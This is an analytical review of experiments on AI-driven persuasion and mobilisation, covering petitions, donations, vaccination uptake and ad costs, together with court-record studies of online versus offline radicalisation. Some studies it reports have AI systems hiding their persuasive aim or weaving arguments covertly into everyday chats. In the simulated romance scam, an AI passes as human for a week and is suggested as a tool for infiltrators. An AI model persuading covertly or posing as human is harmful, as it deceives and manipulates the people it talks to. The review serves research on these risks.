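Social pressure can be applied without meeting in person, through letters or by showing people their friends' faces on a screen. The Environmental Voter Project's *Overview of Experiments Testing the Impact of Volunteer Postcards* reports that postcards combining some social-pressure language with a warning about what people stand to lose raised turnout in several randomised trials between 2022 and 2025. An AI system could write such messages for everyone on a list. But the pressure depends on other people being able to find out what the recipient did. This is possible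 with voting, which leaves a public record, but not with actions that must stay secret, such as hiding a fugitive. Mann and Haenschen note concerns that social pressure may provoke a backlash against the sender.

Some of the pressure does seem to require being in the room, since friends agreed more often in person than on a video call.

Identity is harder to establish remotely. In the first questionnaire experiment, the students wrote from their own university accounts and still got almost no response, though many recipients may never have opened the message. An existing relationship may help, since texts from organisations that people had signed up with had about three times the effect of texts from unknown senders. But people who sign up may also be easier to persuade. An AI system working for a known charity could rely on that charity's reputation, but one working for a new group could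 not.

The experiments are even less informative about how a group could check its recruits. The Hong Kong researchers could ask for evidence that a student had been at the march, but they didn't need to know whether the student was loyal, and a false report would have cost them HK$350. A remote check good enough for that purpose could be useless to a group whose members risk prison.

Some kinds of practical help are easier to give remotely than others. Information is the easiest, yet the Facebook message that linked to polling places but didn't show friends' faces had no detectable effect on turnout. Perhaps most people who wanted to vote already knew where to go. Money can also be sent remotely, and in Hong Kong it worked. Helping people coordinate looks more promising than giving them facts, because the students most often did what they had planned when their classmates had also received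 the offer. An AI system could remind a group of friends, find a time that suits them and match passengers with drivers. Somebody would still have to drive, and the number of seats would limit how many people could get a ride.

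## Paid experiments in which AI asked people to act

In some recent experiments, an AI system asks people to act. Researchers usually pay people from an online panel to chat with it for a few minutes, then give them a chance to act immediately. A control group chats about something unrelated. Because the payment gets everyone into a conversation, these experiments start partway down the funnel.

### Signing a real petition

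Hackenburg and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. Outside the control group, each participant chatted with one of several leading AI models about one of eight real petitions, from organisations such as Save the Children, the Woodland Trust and the Electoral Reform Society. The researchers told the AI to get the participant to sign without revealing that aim. Chats lasted about seven minutes on average. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

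Participants who said they were willing to sign could open the petition. To sign, they had to enter their name and e-mail address, agree to receive e-mails from the organisation and press a button. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only those who finished. The table shows how much the AI's appeal increased action compared with the control group.

| Act | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
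| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Giving part of one's own bonus to the organisation | +£0.08 | |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money for it | +2.3 clicks | |
| Directing charity money to it rather than elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |

The extra 8 pence came out of bonuses of between 50 pence and £4. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, the increase was 12 pence. In the clicking task, each click raised 3 pence, and the extra clicks due to the AI's appeal raised about 7 pence per person. That result was no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, was excluded. Clicking was the only one of these acts that took sustained effort, and the evidence that the AI's appeal increased it is the weakest.

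The second experiment may have produced more signatures partly because its instructions aimed at getting people to act, while the first relied largely on giving them information. But more than half of the 7-point difference probably came from something else, such as newer models or different petitions, because instructions to give facts about the issue raised signing by about 12 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second.

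Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions. They found that the AI's effects were comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger, although the earlier studies varied widely. The AI had an advantage that campaigns rarely have, because the petition appeared on screen as soon as the chat ended and participants had little time to forget, put it off or change their minds. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and signed to please them.

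### Persuading and mobilising

The petition experiments suggest that an AI system can both persuade people (change what they think) and mobilise them (get them to act on views they already hold), but that persuasion and mobilisation work differently.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 15 versions of the conversation in their first experiment, combining five AI models with three kinds of instructions, and compared eight strategies in their second. For each version, they calculated how much it raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing. The versions that raised support most were not the ones that raised signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither could be distinguished from zero.

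These correlations compare versions of a conversation rather than individual people, so a person whose opinion improves could still be more likely to sign. They are also imprecise, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant across 15 versions, and about 0.7 across eight. The experiments could have been too small to detect a moderate link.

There is more convincing evidence that filling a conversation with facts changes opinions more without producing more signatures. Earlier research had found that an AI changes opinions most when it does this. In the first experiment, instructions to use many facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a large pool. But they raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the random instructions. In the second experiment, the same strategy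 was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. The versions that participants said they learned most from also changed opinions most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not produce more signatures.

No other technique stood out. The most successful strategy, which let the AI choose freely among all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points, and the least successful raised it by 16.2. Helping people plan when and how they would act came second, at 21.2 points. That technique is meant to help people carry out an intention later, so it might work better when the act is a week away than it did here.

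In these experiments, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters only seemed harder to persuade because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who moves from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale still opposes the petition and has no reason to sign it, whereas someone who starts at 6 may sign just because they were asked, without changing their opinion. If so, a version of the conversation that is good at softening opponents need not be good at collecting signatures, which would also explain the missing correlation.

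The AI would then increase action most among sympathisers, who also had the most unused potential in the Dutch missile protest. A charity with a list of lapsed supporters could gain more from such a system than a new cause that has to talk to whoever answers.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also found that changes in belief did not always lead to similar changes in action. They had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Arguing against the theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, but arguing for it had little. People may be more willing to half-believe a conspiracy theory than to repeat it in front of others, though a mock post has no real audience.

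### Claude against professional canvassers

A second paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from the fundraising company AppcoUK. The company had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a text chat of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children or keep it. They were not told whether they had been talking to a person.

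| Conversation | Extra donation compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| With a canvasser | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Claude's lead of 14.7 pence is well established, since 2,888 people took part and the confidence interval runs from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. It is less certain that Claude was more than three times as effective, because the canvassers' own effect could have been anywhere from very small to about half of Claude's.

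Much of Claude's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. Only the 6-point gap is a difference in a stage rate.

The canvassers normally work face to face, but in this experiment they had to type. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while the other person was writing. The experiment therefore compares two ways of asking by text and does not test asking in person, so it is more relevant to peer-to-peer texting than to street fundraising.

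Typing speed may explain much of the result. In the paper's other experiments, which measured opinions on policy, champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models replied almost instantly with 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. They did not repeat the donation experiment with a slower Claude. Speed might matter less there, since the petition experiments suggest that giving people many facts changes their opinions more than their actions. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on every question, including those about empathy and help with planning what to do, but people who have just given money may think better of whoever asked for it.

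Claude's effect on giving did not last. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the experiment, the researchers invited the participants back and gave them a new £1 bonus. Neither the earlier chat with Claude nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect on how much people gave this time. Claude's lead had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, and the remaining lead could be due to chance. In the experiments on opinions, a little of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, when it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

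This fading does not matter for a single gift, because the charity already has the money, but it would matter for a march planned for the autumn. Monthly gifts fall in between, since they continue until the donor cancels. An AI system might sign up many monthly donors while they are enthusiastic, but the follow-up gives no evidence that they would stay longer than donors recruited on the doorstep.

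### A message or a conversation

An AI system can also write one appeal and send it to everybody, which is simpler than talking with each person. White, Allen and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*. Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which charity evaluators rate as one of the most effective in the world. They did this before and after a conversation with an AI, a fixed message written by an AI, or an unrelated conversation. In a later version, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, which covers 1,949 people, the conversation raised gifts to the foundation by 45.9% and the message raised them by 28.7%.

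These are relative increases. If people would otherwise have given the foundation 30 cents, they would give about 39 after the message and 44 after the conversation. The message alone produced nearly two thirds of the conversation's gain. All of the money went to charity either way, so the experiment shows that an AI can redirect a gift, but not that it can get people to give up money they would have kept.

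AI-written appeals do slightly better than those written by amateurs. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six short social media posts for cancer charities and let them share out a ten-cent bonus. In the first of two experiments, each AI-written post received an average of 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for each post by students trained in behavioural science. In the second, members of the public wrote the human posts, competing for a $10 prize, and the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. None of the human writers was a professional fundraiser. Since all six posts drew on the same ten cents, some of the money given to the AI-written posts might otherwise have gone to the others.

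The same experiments tested whether adapting an appeal to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity helps. Adapted posts did no better than general ones in the first experiment and somewhat better in the second (13.7% of the bonus compared with 11.1%). Posts adapted to the wrong kind of reader did worse than correctly adapted ones. Wrong guesses about some readers could therefore cancel out what an AI system gains from adapting its message to others.

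Better writing may not change results outside such experiments. The petition website Change.org released an AI writing tool in Australia ten weeks later than elsewhere, so researchers could compare the two groups of users. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, an analysis of 1.5 million petitions, found that the tool changed the wording of petitions and made them more alike, but did not make them more successful.

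Donors may also object when they learn that an AI was involved. Niu, Wang and colleagues found in *AI helps until you say it does* that fundraising letters raised donations by similar amounts whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect disappeared when the letter disclosed that AI had played a part, even if it had only edited the text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Both results could be right if people accept an argument from a machine but feel less obliged to give when a machine asks. Claude's lead over the canvassers might therefore have been smaller if participants had known whether they were talking to Claude or a person.

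### Bonus money and larger stakes

In all of these donation experiments, people gave away money that the researchers had just given or promised them, which makes it much easier to be generous. In the experiments by Caffier and colleagues, 90% and 77% of participants gave away at least part of their ten cents, whereas only 0.24% of the members of the Save Darfur Cause ever donated. The level of giving in a bonus experiment therefore can't be used to predict how many people would donate their own money. The difference between the groups is more informative, but it could also shrink if people had to give their own money.

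In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. People who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody. These differences could be due to chance, but given these figures, talking to ChatGPT is unlikely to have raised donations by more than about £1.

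The AI's instructions probably explain the different result better than the larger sum does. ChatGPT had instructions only to discuss the decision, while the AI in the other experiments had instructions to get a signature or a donation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. It endorsed what the other person was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Without instructions to persuade, ChatGPT mostly went along with what people already wanted, so a campaign would have to tell its system to persuade them.

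Participants nonetheless rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, which is further evidence that good ratings don't necessarily lead to action. Everyone who talked to ChatGPT knew it was an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they were talking to one, even though the researchers had promised that there would be no deception. Human recruiters who work by text may increasingly have to start by proving that they are human.

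People may also be more willing to do what an AI asks than what a human asks in a longer deception. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated romance-baiting scam in which participants trusted the chatbot more than human operators and were more likely to follow its request. Researchers can't ethically let participants lose their savings in such a simulation, and none of the experiments in this section asked people to attend a meeting, join a group or risk arrest. Extending results about signatures to these acts would assume that the same people respond to both requests, but in the Danish refugee survey, different factors predicted low-risk and high-risk activity.

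### From a signature to a gift

In the invented campaign from the first section, 10,000 of the million people contacted finish a conversation. If the AI's appeal raised signing among them by 19.7 points, as in the petition experiment, it would produce 1,970 extra signatures, or about one for every 500 people contacted. At M+R's rate for gifts made straight after signing (0.34%), those signatures would lead to about 7 gifts.

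Those 1,970 people also agreed to receive e-mails. If they gave as often as the average subscriber to a charity's e-mail list, they would make about 30 gifts over the next year. That estimate is probably too high, because those lists include past donors, while these people signed after an AI persuaded them to.

The number of finished conversations is the least certain part of this calculation. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of someone's attention cost about £2, from which Claude raised 21 pence for Save the Children. A real campaign would have to attract people without paying them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that conversations on a chosen political subject seldom arise by themselves.

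People who talk to a campaign's AI without being paid would also include more sympathisers than a paid panel. Sympathisers responded most in the petition experiments, so the effect could be larger than 19.7 points. But many of them would have signed without the conversation if the first message had included a link. A campaign could measure what the conversation adds by sending half of its list the link and the other half an invitation to chat, then comparing signatures across everyone contacted in each half, including those who never replied.

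## AI conversations outside paid surveys: reaching people, keeping them and building trust

Advertising is the obvious way for a campaign to get people to talk to its AI without paying them, and one group of researchers has calculated the cost.

### What a conversation costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. Paid experiments measure only acceptance.

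On the second step alone, AI did no better than ordinary campaign material. In the first of two experiments, Americans either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. Both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The second experiment used real campaign advertisements on three issues, and again the AI had no advantage.

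Chen and colleagues then calculated what it costs to change one person's mind for at least a month:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ lasting effect of one exposure

| Method | Cost of one exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| AI chat, through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
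| AI chat, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| AI chat, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The conversation prices come from small trials. The team spent $199.74 on Meta ads and got 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. Running the AI cost about 5 cents more per conversation. Offering users $1 nearly quadrupled the number of conversations per dollar of advertising, and the savings on ads exceeded the payments.

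The ranking in the last column is much less reliable than the prices. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduced the video's effect from 5 points to 0.05, but assumed that a chat would keep its whole effect. At these prices, chatting costs less per persuaded voter only if the advertisement keeps less than about 1.4% to 2.1% of the video's effect, depending on how the campaign finds people to chat with. At the experts' median guess, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

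Two reasons to discount the advertisement more heavily are that campaigns often have minimal effects and that someone who answers a chatbot is at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues also found that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did.

The price per conversation is more useful to a campaign that wants action. If each $3.68 chat raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, as in the paid experiment, each extra signature would cost about $19. The real cost is probably higher, because many of these conversations were very short.

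### How far advertising can go

Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale up than AI conversations. That is clearly true if the conversations are limited to Prolific, which has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Chatting with all of them would persuade about 5,500 people.

Their case is weaker for Meta. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 0.9% wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000 of them, or 440 per million. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, or 500 per million. On these assumptions, the two methods would persuade nearly the same share of the people they reach.

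Extrapolating from 8,253 people to 130 million is a big leap, however. The most willing people tend to respond first, and people may have been more willing to answer because a university placed the advertisements. Platforms may also block automated accounts, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks to become more common as AI improves.

Newer models are better at the second step. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that four models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the $74 estimate would fall to about $47. The journal version of the original paper kept almost the same range as before, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

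### Using a chatbot people already have

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise for conversations. Joshua Kalla, who worked on both cost papers, later helped test whether such a company could slip persuasion into everyday chatbot use. Velez and colleagues, by contrast, built their own chatbot and had to recruit users by e-mailing 4.97 million registered voters in three American states. Although the study paid participants, only 4,423 enrolled, about one in 1,100.

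After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. One version argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Keeping people was much easier than finding them. Eight weeks later, 81% answered the final survey, though participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations and $10 for the survey.

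The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to argue its position on basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users assigned to this version had seen any mention of the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% had still seen no mention of it by the end. Eight weeks with this version changed opinion on paying everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. A single open conversation about the subject changed it by 21 points.

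Lack of exposure explains only part of that difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the arguments, the effect was less than a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the AI in the open one.

The covert version also made users slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it, but they did not send noticeably fewer messages. A chatbot can argue for a policy by mentioning it in passing, but a request to act, such as an invitation to a meeting, would be harder to hide.

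A company could instead wait for people to raise a subject themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms. Because so many people use chatbots, that is a lot of conversations, and the people in them are already interested. But only whoever controls the chatbot can use this approach, and people promoting a new cause would still have to find their own audience.

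### How people judge a campaign that uses AI

People may also refuse to talk once they know a campaign is using AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them, then described a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk about it. They randomly varied whether the conversation was described as being with a person or an AI chatbot, and whether its stated aim was to inform or persuade.

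| Effect of using AI, on seven-point scales | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation behind it | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |

People disliked the use of AI but were no less willing to talk. The estimates for willingness are precise enough to make a drop of more than about a fifth of a point unlikely in either country. On willingness, British participants who usually avoid political conversations reacted comparatively well to the AI, so it might reach some people who would refuse to talk to a canvasser.

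If real behaviour follows this pattern, an AI campaign could get a normal number of replies while damaging the sender's reputation and making people avoid the next campaign. A long-established charity has more to lose from that than an unknown group. But these are reactions to an imagined conversation with an opponent, and sympathisers who hear from their own side may be more forgiving.

### A chatbot and a vaccination

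In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could lead parents to get their daughters vaccinated against HPV, which requires a clinic visit. HPV causes almost all cervical cancer. The study covered parents of girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, in 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China. Parents in a randomly chosen half of the classes got a link to a chatbot that used GPT-4 and a database of official health information. The other parents got only the usual local vaccination promotion.

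| After two weeks | Chatbot group (1,294 parents) | Usual promotion (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to have their daughter vaccinated | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Had consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Had booked or completed a vaccination | 7.1% (92) | 1.8% (25) |
| Had completed a vaccination | 1.3% (17) | 0.1% (1) |

The share of parents who booked or completed a vaccination was 3.9 times as high in the chatbot group. Most of that difference had appeared by the time parents consulted a professional, as the chatbot increased the number of consultations 2.8-fold. If everyone who booked had a consultation first, about 14% of consultations led to a booking or vaccination in the chatbot group and 10% in the other, a 1.4-fold difference.

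The chatbot had no detectable effect on willingness, which fell slightly in both groups. More than 70% of parents were willing from the start, so the chatbot seems to have helped willing parents act, much as the AI did in the petition experiments. Reminders may also have contributed, because coordinators sent the chatbot group the link every four days.

Official records confirmed that only 18 girls had received the vaccine. The 99 bookings were reported by parents, and some may never have led to a vaccination. Parents had to pay for the vaccine, and the version most of them preferred cost $183 a dose. That version was in such short supply that people usually waited half a year or longer, so more chatbot conversations would not have produced more doses of it. Hou and colleagues think cost and waiting time may have stopped many parents after the consultation.

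About a fifth of parents dropped out before the final survey, in nearly equal numbers from each group. If none of them booked or completed a vaccination, the rates would be 5.7% and 1.5%, which is still almost a fourfold difference.

In the trial, class teachers invited the parents, and 3,304 of the 3,894 they approached (85%) agreed to take part and completed the first survey. Of the parents offered the chatbot, 81% used it. They typically logged in once, and the median session lasted about three minutes. By comparison, 0.9% of people who saw a stranger's advertisement on Meta wrote two messages, even though they were offered a dollar.

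Much of this contrast must be because parents already knew the teachers and the subject was their own daughters' health. The vaccination also benefits the family that pays for it, so the results may not carry over to actions that mainly help a cause.

### A week with an AI partner

The parents had only brief contact with the chatbot, but the AI in the simulated romance scam mentioned earlier had a week to build trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, volunteers texted with two partners every day, believing that both were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI built on Claude and GPT-4o. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

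Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (about ten) installed the app the AI recommended and 18% (about four) installed the one the human recommended, a difference of only about six people. The AI suggested a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have had more use for the first. The human partners did the job as part of their regular work, without the experience or the fear of punishment that drives workers in scam compounds.

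The evidence that people felt closer to the AI is stronger. They rated it clearly higher on emotional trust and connection, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. They also rated it higher on reliability, but that difference could be due to chance. Someone deciding whether to follow a partner into danger would presumably care more about reliability than about how well the partner listens.

Even in a study that offered a small payment, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew during the week, citing lack of time or interest. An AI that needs weeks to build trust will lose people too, though it can lose far more of them than a human recruiter could and still succeed.

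Trust seems to grow slowly when people know they are talking to an AI. In the four weeks before Velez and colleagues introduced arguments about basic income, average trust in their chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Users who trusted it more may have been easier to persuade later, but the difference was too uncertain to tell.

### What remote trust is enough for

A request to install a free app is small, but victims of real romance scams often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to someone they have never met. Trust built remotely can therefore be enough to get people to take a very costly action, at least when the cost is money and they expect to get it back with a profit.

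The size of these losses doesn't show how often such trust develops, because scam workers contact large numbers of people and drop most of the unpromising ones early. The victims may be a tiny share of everyone contacted. AI could let scammers contact and screen many more people. In one scam operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact or built trust. Insiders from across the industry said that senior staff take over to extract the money, because a mistake at that stage would waste weeks of work. If AI automated the earlier conversations, the number of senior staff could therefore limit how many people an operation can defraud.

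Attachment can also lead people to act on behalf of an AI. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so much that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Complaining online takes little effort, though, so the episode doesn't show how many of those users would have travelled to a protest.

Scammers only want their victims' money, so they have little need to trust them. A group that has to vet its members does need to trust them, but a week of friendly messages would show it only what a recruit chose to type. The AI in the romance study passed as human for a week, so an infiltrator could use a similar system to pose as a recruit.

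## Court records of extremists and of people hired online for sabotage

Researchers can't ask volunteers to risk prison, so evidence about the most dangerous actions comes mainly from police and court records. Most of the extremists in these records acted out of conviction. Since 2022 the records have also included many people who took money from Russia or Iran for sabotage or spying, sometimes without knowing who was paying.

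### Jihadist attackers in Western countries

*Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (Hamid and Ariza, 2022) examines whether people who radicalise, meaning they come to hold extreme views that justify violence, are more dangerous if they do so online than in person. The report, published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, covers 439 people involved in 245 jihadist plots in eight Western countries between January 2014 and January 2021. Of these plots, 93 led to attacks and 152 failed before that point.

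Hamid and Ariza judged that 54% of these people had radicalised mostly offline, among relatives, friends or recruiters in places such as mosques and prisons. Another 18% had radicalised mostly online. For nearly all the rest, either both settings mattered or too little was known.

| | Mostly offline | Mostly online |
|---|---|---|
| People | 238 | 77 |
| Completed an attack | 68 (29%) | 9 (12%) |
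| Completion rate of those who acted alone | 60% | 18% |
| Completion rate of those who acted in groups | 19% | 5% |
| Deaths caused | 370 | 7 |

People who had radicalised offline were about two and a half times as likely to complete an attack as those who had radicalised online. The report also gives a threefold difference, calculated by dividing completed attacks by thwarted ones instead of by the total of both. About three quarters of the offline plotters acted in groups, which police stopped more often, while the online plotters were split evenly between groups and lone actors. The overall rates therefore understate the difference between offline and online plotters who were otherwise similar. The gap in deaths is a much less reliable guide to the future, because a few very large attacks, such as those in Paris in 2015 and Nice in 2016, caused so many of the deaths.

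Online plotters may fail more often because talking online exposes them. Several looked for help on social media and found a police informant or an undercover officer. The offline plotters were 1.5 times as likely to be known to the police, yet more of them succeeded. Eight people had apparently radicalised through propaganda without talking to anyone, online or offline, and all eight completed their attacks, though they killed nobody. Hamid and Ariza put people in this category only when the authorities had publicly described them that way, which may happen more often after an attack than after an early arrest.

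The completion rates are probably too high for both groups, because some thwarted plots never become public and quietly abandoned plots go unrecorded. If online plotters leave more evidence, a larger share of their failures will be in the data. But lowering the offline plotters' completion rate to 12% would take about 340 unrecorded failures, which is more than the number of offline plotters in the study. So at least part of the difference is probably real.

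### Convicted extremists in England and Wales

Records from English and Welsh prisons seem to support the opposite conclusion. *The Internet and radicalisation pathways* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2022) analyses risk assessments of 437 people who already held extremist views when they entered prison. Psychologists and probation officers wrote the assessments. They had access to restricted information and had interviewed most of the prisoners.

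The share who had radicalised at least partly online rose from 8% of those sentenced before 2007 to 92% of those sentenced between 2019 and 2021. Of that last group, 59% had radicalised primarily online. This was a recent change. *Online radicalisation*, an earlier study by the same team (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall), found few such cases among 235 people assessed up to 2017.

The 59% comes from only about 64 people. Kenyon and colleagues suggest that pandemic lockdowns may explain part of the increase. But someone who radicalised during the first lockdown could have reached court in about October 2020 at the earliest, and only 11 of the 64 were sentenced from then on. A more likely source of error is that assessors had begun to pay more attention to the internet, and so mentioned it more in recent reports.

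The assessors also rated each person's engagement (involvement in a cause and identification with it), intent (readiness to break the law or use violence for it) and capability (the means to do serious harm). People who had radicalised primarily online were rated lowest on all three. Those influenced both online and offline were rated highest on engagement and intent, while those who had radicalised offline were rated highest on capability.

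Kenyon and colleagues conclude that offline contacts strengthen commitment, but committed people may also seek out others who share their views. The assessors knew what each person had done, so their ratings aren't independent of the crimes. Reconvictions provide a separate check. Of the people with mixed influences, 10% were later convicted of another terrorism offence, compared with 3% of the online group and 2% of the offline group. These figures are only a rough guide because some people had been free to reoffend for much longer than others.

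### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they count different people. Everyone in the GNET data had attacked or plotted to attack, but only 31% of the English and Welsh convicts had. Among the convicts who had radicalised primarily online, 16% had attacked or plotted to attack, and 57% had committed their offence entirely online, for example by distributing terrorist material. People who offended only online raise the online share in the prison data but do not appear in the GNET data.

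Among attackers, both studies found that those who had radicalised online were less likely to complete their plots than those who had radicalised offline. In England and Wales, 18% of the attackers who had radicalised online completed their plots, compared with 22% of those with mixed influences and 58% of those who had radicalised offline. The 18% is about three people. The 58% is twice the GNET figure partly because the prison study covers every ideology and some much easier crimes. Of the offline attackers' plots, 13% involved vandalism or criminal damage and 15% an unarmed assault. However, the prison data leave out attackers who died, many of whom had completed their attacks.

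The periods differ too. The GNET study combines seven years, while the move online in England and Wales appears mainly in the last three years of those data. The GNET data may show the same change, since 38% of the minors had radicalised mostly online, compared with 15% of the adults.

Changes in the law also affect who is in the records. Since the Terrorism Act 2006, British courts have been able to convict people for spreading terrorist material, so the records now include people who never did anything offline. Some of the recorded increase in online radicalisation may therefore be due to more prosecutions for online offences.

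Coding someone as "online" or "offline" is also difficult. Whittaker (2020), in *Understanding the Online and Offline Dynamics of Terrorist Pathways*, looked at 231 Islamic State cases in the United States. More than nine in ten people had used the internet, but only five had probably radicalised purely online. Of those in contact with like-minded people online, 82% also had such contacts offline. One criminal complaint described a man's online activity for 60 pages without mentioning anything he did offline. Online messages leave evidence that a prosecutor can quote and private conversations in person usually don't, so researchers who rely on such documents will tend to overestimate how much happens online.

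### What people did online before planning an attack

*Identifying distinct types of internet use* (Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, 2025), a later study of the English and Welsh data, separates 377 convicts by what they did online. All had some online activity related to their radicalisation or plans. Of the 109 who had planned or committed an attack, 31 completed it and the authorities intercepted the other 78.

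| Online activity | Share who planned or committed an attack |
|---|---|
| Looked for practical information about attacks | 86% |
| Only read about extremist ideas and groups | 30% |
| Talked with fellow believers or spread propaganda | 21% |

The first figure is less useful than it looks because it is based on only about 33 people. Looking for practical information is also often part of planning an attack, so the predictor partly measures the planning it is meant to predict.

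The talkers in the data include many people convicted for what they said, which lowers the share of attackers among them, so the 21% is weak evidence that people who talk a lot online rarely act. Someone can go to prison just for spreading propaganda, but the police may not notice someone who quietly reads it until that person plans something worse. Schumann and colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups in engagement or intent, so the talkers were apparently about as committed as the others. The study can't show whether talking made them more or less likely to attack.

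### The ties of foreign fighters

Joining a war abroad is a major commitment in itself, and it usually requires someone there to accept the recruit. In *Social Network Analysis of German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq*, Reynolds and Hafez studied 99 Germans who went to fight in those countries or tried to. They found "meager support" for the idea that social media had radicalised these people. Personal ties were a much better explanation, and nearly 80% of the fighters belonged to a single connected network.

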